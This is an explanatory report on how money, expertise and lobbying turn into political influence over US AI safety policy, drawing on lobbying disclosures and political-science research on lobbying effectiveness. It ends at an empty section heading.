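# How far money and expertise can buy political influence for AI safety policy

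## What is political capital, and who has how much to spend on AI policy?

Political capital is the trust, favours, alliances and perceived power to reward or punish that let a person or group influence political decisions. It can be built, spent and lost. People who want governments to reduce the risks of advanced AI mostly start with donors, research skill and staff who understand the technology, rather than with political capital. Many opponents of new AI rules also start with money and expertise. Neither side can pass or block a law with these alone, because laws need the votes of politicians, who have their own constituents, allies and ambitions. Conversion means turning money, knowledge or labour into political capital, and political capital into policy.

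In 2022, 1,332 federal lobbyists worked on AI, according to *Generative Influence*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. By 2025 the number was 3,570, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists, though for many of them AI was just one of several issues.

### Capital, money, access and success

Academics and journalists use the term "political capital" persistently, according to an abstract on Sociology Index, which locates it in the relations between publics and politics. But the journalist Michael Hirsh, whose criticism appears in doc.surf's *Political capital*, thinks people often misunderstand the idea and that it does little to explain power. His criticism has some merit, because it is easy to watch somebody win, conclude that they had political capital, and then use that capital to explain the win. Analysts can avoid this circular reasoning by checking before the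 vote who returns a group's calls, who will put their name on its bill, and who worries about crossing it.

Lawmakers' worry about being opposed matters a good deal. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, a group that White House adviser David Sacks backs, planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to support and oppose. A lawmaker who expects a bad score may change position before the group has spent any money on the race.

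Money, by contrast, is only an input, and a company can double its lobbying budget without gaining an ally. Access, meaning the chance to put a case to a lawmaker, an official or their staff, is closer to political capital, but a meeting commits nobody to anything. Meta's year, as described in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), illustrates these distinctions. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, got a seat on the White House's AI advisory council, which is access. The White House then stepped in to spare him from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety, and a favour of that size looks like political capital. Meta also tried to get legal immunity for the industry written into a bill on children's online safety, but that would be a policy success only if the clause became law.

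Issue One, a political reform group, treats the seat and the favour as bought. Its evidence is mostly the order of events, which would look much the same if the White House simply agreed with the companies.

### From a grant to an enforced rule

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, typically gives AI governance projects $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, according to a *Request for Proposals* with a January 2026 deadline. Suppose it gives a think tank $500,000 to pay a researcher to work out how AI developers should report serious accidents to the federal government. The researcher writes a proposal, a congressional staffer reads it and agrees to a meeting, a senator sponsors a bill, Congress passes it, and an agency enforces it. The effort can fail at any of these five steps.

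The grant may not yield a usable proposal. Researchers earn credit from their peers for original and careful work, while a staffer wants two pages, draft statutory language and an explanation of who pays. A very good paper can also arrive a month after the committee has settled its text.

Whether a researcher gets a meeting depends heavily on who will vouch for them, and many lobbyists are competing for the same attention. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists paid by six big technology and AI companies in the second quarter of 2026, while Congress has 535 voting members. A newcomer can hire lobbyists who already have relationships there, which is faster than building its own, but it loses that access when the contract ends. A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey Starr signed in July names seven lobbyists working on, among other things, "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled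 superintelligence". Two are former members of Congress, the other five have worked for members, and the group has ties to both parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI regulation, seems to have taken a different approach. Legis1, a site that follows lobbying, interprets one of ARI's recent engagements as a bet on technical expertise over revolving-door connections.

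Many friendly meetings with senators produce no action. Sponsoring a bill takes staff time and uses some of the senator's political capital, so the senator wants something in return, such as credit at home, press coverage or a grateful ally. A think tank can reduce the burden with what political scientists call a legislative subsidy, which is free research, drafting and political intelligence that helps lawmakers who already agree do more. It has little effect on lawmakers who disagree or have no interest in AI accidents.

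Members have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, according to a count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, cited in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). To become law, the researcher's bill needs a willing committee chair, time on the floor, usually 60 votes in the Senate, the agreement of the House and a president's signature, and an opponent can stop it at any of these steps. Existing policy therefore has an advantage, known as status quo bias, because blocking change is easier than making it. A bill that starts to move also invites counter-mobilisation, in which opponents organise or spend in response. They may prefer to rewrite the bill instead of killing it, as Meta's immunity clause shows.

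Enforcement can fail even after a law passes. The agency needs a budget, staff who can understand an accident report, and leaders who want to act on one. Some safety lobbyists work on this. Starr's report includes lobbying to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit within the federal standards agency NIST, and to write the centre into law. An administration can fairly easily close or redirect such an office if no statute establishes it.

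People in this field quarrel over where to put effort because the success rates of the five conversions multiply. If each worked half the time (an invented figure), about 3 grants in 100 (0.5 to the fifth power) would end in an enforced rule. A brilliant proposal therefore achieves very little if nobody can get it a sponsor, and raising one conversion's success rate from 10% to 20% doubles the result, as does raising another's from 50% to 100%.

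Real politics doesn't always follow the chain. A bill that dies can still leave behind a senator who trusts the researcher and calls again next year. And even if a rule is enforced, the grant may not have produced it, since Congress might have acted anyway after a bad accident. An action's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and this is usually the hardest thing to find out. The example also covers only inside lobbying, which is direct contact with lawmakers, officials or their staff. Outside lobbying tries to get voters, media or constituents to press lawmakers, and it can sometimes revive a bill that a committee has shelved.

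### What the two sides want

Most of what AI safety groups ask for has to go through the full legislative process. They want developers to disclose their safety plans, report serious incidents, test powerful models for dangerous abilities, let outside auditors check the results, and face liability when their systems cause harm. Starr's report lists bills on risk evaluation, testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, alongside several on export controls for AI chips. A federal agency can't order a company to hand over a model for testing or open its records to an auditor unless a statute lets it. Agencies do have some powers under older laws, and POGO points to civil subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission and the government's choices about which firms get contracts. But an ongoing requirement for every developer generally needs a new law.

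State laws are the exception. Thirty-eight states enacted AI laws in 2025, according to Legis1, and safety groups mostly want to keep them. The venture capitalists and OpenAI president who fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees, want one federal law that would override state laws on the same subject, which is known as preemption. Their argument, as Gage (2026) summarizes it in *The AI Factions*, is that AI will bring abundance, while regulation entrenches the incumbents and helps China. Congress often fails to act, which favors the safety groups here because the industry's allies are the ones who need a new law. Congress rejected preemption twice in 2025, though the Trump administration has since challenged state laws through executive action.

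### The legal vehicles

US law restricts how different kinds of organisation can spend money on politics, so a donor who wants to support the researcher's proposal from paper to vote will probably need to fund more than one kind.

The think tank is most likely a 501(c)(3), a type of charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It can publish research, brief officials and explain what a policy would do, but it can't support or oppose candidates, and it can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Under the formula many charities choose, the lobbying limit rises with the budget, up to $1 million a year. Private foundations face tighter rules and can't earmark a grant for lobbying. So the $500,000 can pay for the proposal, but the think tank has to be careful about how much time its staff put into asking senators to vote for it.

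A 501(c)(4), or advocacy group, may lobby without limit for its cause. It may also spend on elections as long as that isn't its main activity. Donors can't deduct their gifts from their taxes, and the group usually doesn't have to name them publicly. Innovation Council Action and the safety-minded Public First Action are both 501(c)(4)s. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Public First Action $40 million, according to Gage.

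Either kind of group can hire a lobbyist. Registering creates a duty to report but grants no special privileges. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, the filer reports each quarter who lobbied, on which bills, and for roughly how much money. The reports leave out most of the activity around a lobbying campaign, such as supporting research and public advertising.

A political action committee, or PAC, gives money directly to candidates. A person can give a PAC at most $5,000 a year, and an established PAC can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. Americans for Responsible Innovation runs a PAC, which reported to the Federal Election Commission in June (ARI PAC 2026). A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Super PACs grew out of the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*, and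 they have to disclose their donors. When the donor is a 501(c)(4), however, the public sees the group's name but not the names of its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats super PACs and 501(c)(4)s together for that reason.

Axios reported in April 2026 that Public First PAC had transferred $740,000 to a committee for Democrats and $300,000 to another for Republicans. Using separate committees lets the same donors tailor their message to each party's voters.

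Britain and the European Union leave less room for campaign money than the United States does. UK charities may campaign for a change in the law that serves their purpose, but not for a party or candidate. Parties, candidates and outside campaigners all face spending caps around elections, and broadcasters can't sell political advertising, so Britain has nothing quite like a super PAC. It also requires less disclosure of lobbying than the United States, because its statutory register covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials but not companies' own staff. A government with a solid majority can pass most of what it wants, so ministers and their advisers are the people to persuade. In the EU, the European Commission drafts laws, and the Parliament and member states then amend them. Lobbyists declare their budgets in a shared transparency register and must be listed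 there to meet commissioners. Technical expertise probably brings more influence in Brussels than campaign money does, partly because the Commission is unelected and has a lot of detail to fill in.

### Who has how much

Nobody outside the foundations knows how much philanthropic funding goes to AI governance in total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for grant-seekers, bases a tally on public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, and its compiler doesn't know the total of the non-public grants. The size of a typical grant is more certain.

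Staff are nearly as hard to count. American nonprofits report a headcount in their annual tax returns, but the returns come out late and don't separate advocates from researchers. Lobbying reports are more current, so the number of registered lobbyists has to serve as a proxy for staff, though it excludes everyone who writes, organises or runs the office.

Lobbying spending is the best documented input. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, records for both at the time (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). By midyear Anthropic had spent more than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). For the third quarter, POGO added up the filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Gold reported on Meta, the biggest spender among the large technology firms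 (*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

The amounts in the safety groups' filings are small and cover different periods. ARI is the largest spender among the groups in the table. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* gives a running total for that nonprofit, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, and congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* gives one for a group that lobbies about superintelligence in nearly the same words as Starr's report. The U.S. Senate (2025) filing gives a figure for Encode AI, an advocacy group, and the U.S. Senate (2026) filing gives one for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity.

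| Input | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI governance grant, Coefficient Giving | $200,000 to $2 million a year | Call closing January 2026 | *Request for Proposals* |
| Lobbyists for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | 324 | April–June 2026 | Issue One |
| Lobbyists on one safety group's report | 7 | Signed July 2026 | *Lobbying Report* |
| Lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | About $7.5 million | July–September 2026 | POGO |
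| Lobbying by Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 | Gold |
| Lobbying by Alphabet | $5.3 million | April–June 2026 | Issue One |
| Lobbying by Microsoft | About $3 million | April–June 2026 | Issue One |
| Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation | $2.81 million | Total since April 2024 | Legis1 |
| Lobbying by the Future of Life Institute | About $450,000 | Total through March 2026 | congress.wiki |
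| Lobbying by the AI Policy Network | $130,000 | Four filings, to 2026 | congress.wiki |
| Lobbying by Encode AI | $50,000 | April–June 2025 | U.S. Senate |
| Outside lobbyist for the American Security Fund | $30,000 | April–June 2026 | U.S. Senate |

Three AI companies spent more than twice as much in one summer as ARI had spent in over two years. The funders also do some lobbying. According to Legis1, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund filed two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026. The table omits them because neither lists a subject and they may record the same money twice.

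POGO's figures for company lobbying run higher than Issue One's. POGO's growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million, so a trend drawn from combining the two series would be unreliable. The totals also cover everything a company lobbies on, which for Meta and Alphabet includes many issues besides AI.

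They also don't measure opposition to safety rules. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered AI safety standards, among other subjects, and its $40 million gift to Public First Action is many times larger than all the safety groups' lobbying in the table. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore went too far when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Safety advocates do have rich allies, though the biggest is an AI company with its own commercial interest in what the rules say.

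### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock observed that there is surprisingly little money in politics. Governments make decisions worth billions to particular firms, and the firms spend a tiny fraction of that trying to influence those decisions. If firms could buy influence at close to these prices, they should buy far more of it.

A firm should keep spending on lobbying as long as the extra chance of getting its way, multiplied by what the decision is worth, exceeds the extra cost. Suppose a liability law would cost an AI developer $10 billion. Another $1 million of lobbying then pays for itself if it cuts the chance of passage by one hundredth of a percentage point. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most valuable start-ups in history, each spent less than $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Washington's lobbying firms took in a record of almost $130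 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That is still a small sum for an industry of this size.

Perhaps companies don't spend more because an extra million wouldn't change their odds of success, as lawmakers care more about their voters, their party and their own opinions. Perhaps each company hopes that its rivals will pay, since a law that spares one developer usually spares the others too. Status quo bias may also keep the price down, since a firm that only needs a bill to stay in committee has no reason to outbid anyone. And some firms may hold back because visible spending annoys people. Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that draws on AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, told reporters that it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic".

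Part of the puzzle arises because lobbying reports leave out election money. By September 2026, AI developers and a few of their leading executives and investors had put more than $180 million into super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Big Tech's lobbying spending has also nearly doubled since 2020, Fortune (2026) reported. Counting all this money makes the puzzle smaller, but the sums are still modest compared with the stakes.

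How much a donor can achieve for AI safety depends on which explanation is right. If extra money barely moves lawmakers, the safety groups' small budgets hurt them less than the table suggests, and larger budgets would help less too. If companies underspend because each waits for the others, a determined donor could buy influence surprisingly cheaply. If the price is low only for those who want to keep policy as it is, it mostly benefits the other side, except in the fight over state laws.

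## Does lobbying money change policy?

The right explanation of Tullock's puzzle depends on how much an extra dollar of lobbying affects a policy decision. Political scientists and economists have tried to measure this, mostly by studying lobbying in Washington on issues other than AI. Their results conflict less than they seem to. On a typical issue, the side with more money wins about as often as the side with less, but one economist estimates that lobbying returns more than twice what energy firms spend on it, and two others estimate that lobbying on a single climate bill cost the world $60 billion.

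### Ninety-eight ordinary fights

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied ordinary lobbying fights rather than the scandals and famous victories that most stories about lobbying come from. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue they had dealt with. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to what a public insurance programme pays social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified who was on each side, and followed every issue for four years.

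After four years, policy hadn't changed on 58 of the issues, had changed modestly on 13, and had changed significantly on 27. Anyone defending existing policy on those 58 issues got what they wanted, so the book's synopsis, which says 60% of lobbying campaigns failed, is right only about campaigns for change.

Money did little to predict who won. On the 64 issues where at least one side had lobbying expenses, the bigger spender got its preferred outcome 52% of the time. The figure for campaign contributions was 47%. No correlation between a group's resources and its success reached 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Baumgartner and colleagues say resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

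This is partly because rich and poor groups often work together. Telephone companies paid for the entire campaign to abolish a 3% federal excise tax, and they recruited consumer groups and Mexican-American organisations to make the cause more sympathetic, but the tax survived. Everyone on a side wins or loses together, so mixed coalitions weaken any link between a group's own wealth and its success. A safety group with little money can benefit from joining a richer ally if it has a reputation that the ally lacks.

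When one side of an issue had a lot of resources, the other side usually did too, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. Well-funded defenders of existing policy kept it on six of their seven issues. Well-funded challengers got some change on five of their twelve, almost exactly the rate of policy change across the whole sample.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that defending the status quo improved a side's chance of success much more than money did. They estimated each side's chance after two years, holding other factors constant. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources, relative to opponents, raised a defender's chance from 76% to 94% and a challenger's from 17% to 32%. A poorly funded defender was therefore more than twice as likely to succeed as a well-funded challenger. After four years, they could no longer detect any benefit of money to challengers.

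The president's position also mattered a great deal. Defenders had an 88% chance of keeping existing policy when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and 29% when it was. Challengers' chances fell from 24% to 6% when the administration defended existing policy. These estimates rest on few cases, since the administration actively opposed existing policy on only 12 issues and defended it on 18. In one of these cases, ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists and reportedly no paid staff, was among the groups that wanted cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, which the drug industry's powerful trade association opposed. Congress dropped a provision to allow this, but President Clinton brought it in by executive order.

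AI safety groups defend the status quo mainly in the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. The Trump administration opposes many of those laws, which may reduce some of the advantage that defenders usually have.

*"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the same 98 issues to examine whether those who were winning after four years were still winning after 20, and whether business had gained on citizen groups. The abstract doesn't include the answers.

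### Why a weak correlation doesn't settle it

Lobbying could matter a lot and still show almost no correlation with success, because groups choose which bills to lobby on. Suppose an AI company spends $5 million against a liability bill that is likely to pass, and nothing against a bill that nobody takes seriously. If the first bill passes and the second fails, a researcher who compared the two would conclude that lobbying makes companies lose. The opposite error is also possible. A trade association that backs only bills already on their way to passage will look more effective than it is.

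Opponents' responses also hide the effects of lobbying money. If $1 million from one side prompts the other to spend $1 million, each sum may influence lawmakers even though the outcome doesn't change. The first side then gains nothing from its spending, but the second might have lost if it hadn't matched it. Whether money works therefore depends on whether a side is starting a lobbying fight or is already in one.

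Past influence is even harder to see. When Baumgartner and colleagues were writing, American banks made student loans, collected a fee and left the federal government to cover defaults. The banks had won this arrangement years before and only needed to keep it. Anyone studying the issue in a single year would have seen banks spend money and policy stay the same. (Congress ended new lending of this kind in 2010, which fits another of the book's findings, that policy tends to change a lot when it changes at all.) Federal AI law is young, so it contains fewer such victories, but companies that prefer few rules benefit from the status quo without having had to win it.

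The best way around these problems would be to assign lobbying at random. Researchers can do that with expert briefings, but no trade association will let them choose at random which bills it fights. Lerner (2020) knew of no controlled experiment when reviewing the evidence on Congress in *Informational Lobbying*. Economists have instead modeled how firms decide what to spend and used those models to infer the effect of lobbying from what firms spend.

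### Tiny effects and large returns

In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2015) studied the 110th Congress (2007 and 2008). Kang tracked individual policies rather than whole bills because lawmakers often move a provision from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar energy failed in an energy bill and then passed inside the 2008 bank bailout. Members proposed 538 energy policies in those two years, and Congress enacted 45. Energy firms and trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying, but their reports don't show how much they spent on each policy.

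To fill that gap, Kang modelled lobbying as a game between four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Each decides which policies to lobby on and how much to spend, taking the others' choices into account. Kang assumed that a coalition keeps spending on a policy until one more dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of expected benefit. If only one coalition lobbies, and it opposes the policy, the chance of enactment is

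p = π / (1 + βs^γ)

Here π is the chance without lobbying, s is the amount spent, β is how effective the spending is, and γ determines how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish. Kang estimated γ at about 0.29, so doubling spending increases s^γ by only about 22%.

Kang found that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of 0.054 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 1,850. Competition between lobbyists explains only part of why the effect was so small, since about 20% of it cancelled out where both sides lobbied.

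Kang's estimates also favour opponents, though the evidence is weak. When no one else is lobbying, $3 million spent opposing a policy lowers its chance of passing by up to 1.2 percentage points, while the same amount spent supporting it raises that chance by no more than 0.05 points. The margin of error on the opponents' figure includes zero, and Kang notes that the gap can disappear under a different formula.

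Even so, Kang estimated the average return on lobbying at 137% to 152%, depending on the coalition. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and the average policy was worth about $802 million to it. An extra 0.09 percentage points is therefore worth about $720,000, or roughly two and a half times what the coalition spent.

The high return partly results from Kang's assumptions, though. If each coalition spends until its last dollar only breaks even, and earlier dollars always do more than later ones, the average dollar must earn a profit unless startup costs consume it, so the model could hardly have produced a loss. Kang also infers what policies are worth from how firms behave. The inferred values look sensible, since the average for a policy that directly affects renewable energy is $770 million, close to the $736 million average for energy policies with a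 stated budget, most of them for renewables. But a firm that lobbies out of habit, or because its lobbyists sell their services well, may earn much less than Kang calculates.

If the return is real, Tullock's puzzle is even harder to explain, because firms are passing up easy profits. Kang suspects limited access may be one reason. The coalitions in the model can start lobbying on any issue for a small fee, while a newcomer to Washington may be unable to reach policymakers. An AI safety group with a new grant shouldn't expect the return that an established oil lobby gets.

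Kang also measured only what happens once a policy is in a bill. Lobbyists may have more influence over whether a proposal is written at all. Kang therefore warns against concluding that banning lobbying would barely change policy.

### The Waxman–Markey climate bill

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode found a far larger effect on the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate in 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago institute where Rode worked. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) reported that this was around 14% of all recorded lobbying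 spending at the time.

Meng and Rode first estimated how much each company stood to gain or lose from a cap-and-trade law, without relying on companies' public statements. They used a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet shows how likely traders think the event is. Whenever the odds of the law passing moved, they looked at which companies' share prices moved too. For example, if the odds rose by 10 points and an oil company's shares fell by 0.5% for no other reason, the full law would presumably cost that company about 5% of its value. Firms with more to gain or lose spent more on lobbying.

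The relationship between stakes and spending differed between the bill's likely winners and likely losers. Using a model of lobbying as a contest, Meng and Rode concluded from this difference that the losers lobbied more effectively. According to EPIC, the losers also spent less than the winners, who included General Electric. Meng and Rode calculate that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. An earlier estimate they used put the climate damage from failing to pass the bill at about $467 billion worldwide, so the 13-point drop amounts to roughly $60 billion in expected damage.

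The 55% and 42% are model estimates rather than observations, and they have changed a little with revisions to the model. An earlier abstract on EPIC's site gave a fall of up to 12 points and a cost of $45 billion. emLab's *The social cost of political lobbying around climate policy* makes clear that the method works only for companies with a share price, so it can't score private firms or environmental groups. The estimates also cover only one bill, which economists chose to study because it was so important and so heavily lobbied.

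That last point explains much of the difference between Kang's 0.054 points and Meng and Rode's 13. Kang averaged over hundreds of provisions, most of which never got out of committee, and a coalition typically spent a few hundred thousand dollars on each. Waxman–Markey was a close contest that drew a thousand times as much spending. A federal law on frontier AI would probably be more like Waxman–Markey, while a clause on incident reporting in a defence bill might be more like the provisions Kang studied.

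Meng and Rode don't know why the losers did better. They told Gabbatiss that losers might organise more easily, know more about what the policy would do to them, or have other business with the same lawmakers. They suggest giving free emission permits to the firms with most reason to fight, which in their model reduces lobbying against the bill and improves its chances. Lawmakers can do something similar in an AI safety bill by exempting small developers or phasing in the duties, though each concession leaves the public with less protection.

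### Do the biggest lobbies always get their way?

Political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page are often cited for the view that organised interests run Washington. For around 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls, they recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the ten industries that lobby most. These positions predicted government decisions far better than public opinion did.

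The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* argues that Gilens and Page's results are compatible with those of Baumgartner and colleagues, because Gilens and Page studied the few groups big enough to win, while Baumgartner and colleagues studied groups of all sizes. More than 10,000 organisations pay for lobbying in Washington each year, and most of them get little notice. A small top tier can afford dozens of lobbyists, whose constant presence may deter opponents from challenging them. The top 100 business lobbies account for 37% to 48% of all business lobbying spending, depending on the year, and 91% of those in the top tier in 2011 were still there in 2012.

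Nonprofits can join the top tier of lobbying spenders for less than companies can. By 2009, a business needed to spend about $4.9 million a year, in 2012 dollars, to be in the top 100 businesses, while a non-business group needed about $940,000 to be in the top 100 of its kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation has averaged a little over $1 million a year since 2024, which is around the non-business threshold after adjusting for inflation. Meta spent more than the business threshold in a single quarter.

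But size can't be the whole explanation, because Baumgartner and colleagues found no relationship between success and how many of *Fortune* magazine's 25 most powerful lobbies were on each side of an issue. On 17 of the 98 issues, these lobbies were on opposing sides.

Gilens and Page compared interest groups with the public, while Baumgartner and colleagues compared them with rival groups. Organised groups can have much more influence than voters even if, when they fight each other, each side wins about half the time. Gilens and Page also recorded what groups wanted rather than what they spent. Most proposals fail, so a lobby that usually opposes change will usually get its way, sometimes without doing anything.

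Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record which organisations support or oppose each bill. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used these records and found that lobbying predicted whether bills succeeded, especially when it was against them. Lobbying didn't win over legislators on the relevant committees, but it strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda. Some of this may be lobbyists backing bills that the leadership already planned to bring up. Still, it suggests that researchers are more likely to find lobbying's influence in agenda-setting than in votes.

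A lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that an ally in Congress had voted as the lobbyist wanted on a bill but refused to press other members to do the same. The lobbyist blamed the ally's wish to raise money from business, particularly high-tech companies. Anyone who counted only votes would have recorded that member as unaffected by money.

Lerner attached a level of confidence to each conclusion of the 2020 review, which is more than most academics do:

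| Conclusion about lobbying Congress | Lerner's confidence |
|---|---|
| Giving lawmakers information can shift policy | 85% |
| Well-resourced groups are in general no more or less likely to succeed | 80% |
| A dollar against a proposal does more than a dollar for it | 70% |
| Lobbying works better on issues with low salience | 65% |
| Lobbying more than the other side makes winning slightly more likely | 60% |

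The second and last rows seem to contradict each other, but both can be true if a group's own wealth matters little and its advantage over its opponents matters a bit more, as Baumgartner and colleagues also found. The fourth row, on salience (how much attention the public pays to an issue), implies that lobbying by both sides will become somewhat less effective as voters take more interest in AI. Lerner considers the evidence in this field considerably worse than in other areas of social science, so funding decisions should not rely heavily on any of these numbers.

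The third row has the most support. Three studies using different methods (Kang; Meng and Rode; Butler and Miller) found an advantage for opponents, though Kang's result depends on the formula used.

### When does $1 million break even?

Donors sometimes argue that lobbying must be worth trying because so much is at stake. In Meng and Rode's figures, for example, if 13 percentage points of the climate bill's chance of passing were worth $60 billion, passing it was worth about $460 billion ($60 billion divided by 0.13). Counting benefits to the whole world, spending $1 million to support the bill would therefore break even if it raised the chance of passing by about 0.0002 percentage points, or 1 chance in 460,000 ($1 million divided by $460 billion).

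This bar is so low that almost any use of the money seems to clear it. A donor would need the same 0.0002 points however they spent the $1 million, because the calculation uses only the value of the bill and the amount spent. It shows that the stakes were enormous, but judging whether the money works requires separate evidence.

Dividing 13 points by $700 million doesn't give a donor the answer either, because the 13 points are the net result of both sides' lobbying and went against the bill. A donor also needs to know what the next $1 million will do, which may be far less than the average million did.

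Kang's estimates show roughly how much the value of a donation depends on what others have already spent, although they come from much smaller fights. When nobody else is lobbying, a supporter's first $1 million adds at most 0.036 points, well over a hundred times the break-even figure. If a supporting coalition has already spent $350 million, another $1 million adds at most 0.00016 points, which is slightly below break-even.

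The stakes of an AI safety bill are also uncertain. Economists have spent decades estimating the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but they have no comparable figure for the harm an incident-reporting rule would prevent. A donor who believes advanced AI could kill everyone will get a break-even figure much smaller than 0.0002 points, while one who thinks the risk is exaggerated may conclude that the bill isn't worth passing.

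The donation could also make the bill less likely to pass. If $1 million in support alarms an opponent into spending $1 million against it, and the opponent's money has more effect, the donor would have done better to give nothing. For a bill worth $460 billion, a 0.0002-point drop in the chance of passage does as much harm as an equal rise does good, and researchers cannot measure an effect that small or even tell whether it helps or hurts the bill.

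## When do lawmakers listen to experts?

Lobbying money mostly pays people to gather information and give it to lawmakers, so its effect depends on whether lawmakers listen, and to whom. In several experiments, researchers randomly chose which lawmakers would get a briefing. Legislators in one state became somewhat more likely to support a bill after a legislative staffer explained it to them, but similar briefings from an outside advocate had no detectable effect.

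### Three theories of lobbying with information

Suppose the researcher who wants AI developers to report serious accidents has time to brief only one of three senators. The first has already sponsored an AI safety bill, the second leans towards regulation but has been meeting AI companies' lobbyists, and the third hasn't formed a view.

If lobbying works by persuasion, an AI safety researcher should meet with undecided senators. Lawmakers are often unsure what a bill would do or how their voters will react, and lobbyists know more because they have spent money finding out. But senators know that a lobbyist can gain by distorting the truth, so they have reason to discount what the researcher tells them unless both want similar things, the facts are easy to check, or the researcher will need their trust again.

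Lobbyists spend most of their time with lawmakers who already agree with them, which looks wasteful if they want to change minds. *Counteractive Lobbying* (Austen-Smith and Wright, 1994) explains some of these visits as attempts to keep the other side from winning over a group's allies. On this theory, an AI safety researcher should brief a senator who leans towards supporting a bill, to answer what AI companies have said, but has no reason to see the bill's sponsor, whose mind nobody is likely to change.

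Yet lobbyists visit their strongest allies most. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that this makes sense if lobbyists mainly offer free help (a "legislative subsidy") rather than arguments. Lawmakers have to work to influence a bill, but they care about many issues and their staff have little time for each. The researcher should therefore go to the sponsor, who will use the help.

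Hall and Deardorff assume that an office has limited time to divide between issues. Suppose, with invented figures, that each senator's staff have 100 hours a week, and that the sponsor's staff spend 60 of them on AI while the leaning senator's staff spend 20. The researcher does 10 hours of AI work for each office, perhaps by writing a speech. If both offices keep dividing their effort in the same proportions, total AI work rises from 60 hours to 66 for the sponsor and from 20 to 22 for the leaning senator, because staff use the rest of the time they save on other issues. The same 10 hours of help therefore add three times as much AI work for the sponsor as for the leaning senator.

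Most help is useful only if the office also spends its own time on the issue. A draft amendment has no effect until a staffer checks the details and finds other members to support it. Hall and Deardorff compare such help to a matching grant, because it reduces the staff time needed to make progress on AI relative to other issues, and so encourages staff to work on AI. They also expect lobbyists to favour allies who can get more done in an hour, such as committee chairs and party leaders.

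They accept that lobbyists sometimes try to persuade. Persuasion makes sense when a lawmaker has only a weak preference, the matter is likely to come to a public vote, and the result is in doubt. These conditions don't often coincide, because lawmakers settle so much in committee or in private. Even before a close vote, the researcher might do better to tell the bill's sponsor which colleagues are wavering and why, and let the sponsor talk to them.

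The subsidy theory is fairly encouraging for safety groups, since it implies that sympathetic lawmakers will welcome a group even if it has no campaign money or large membership. But good research and experienced lobbyists are expensive, so richer groups can give their allies more help.

### The same facts from a staffer and a lobbyist

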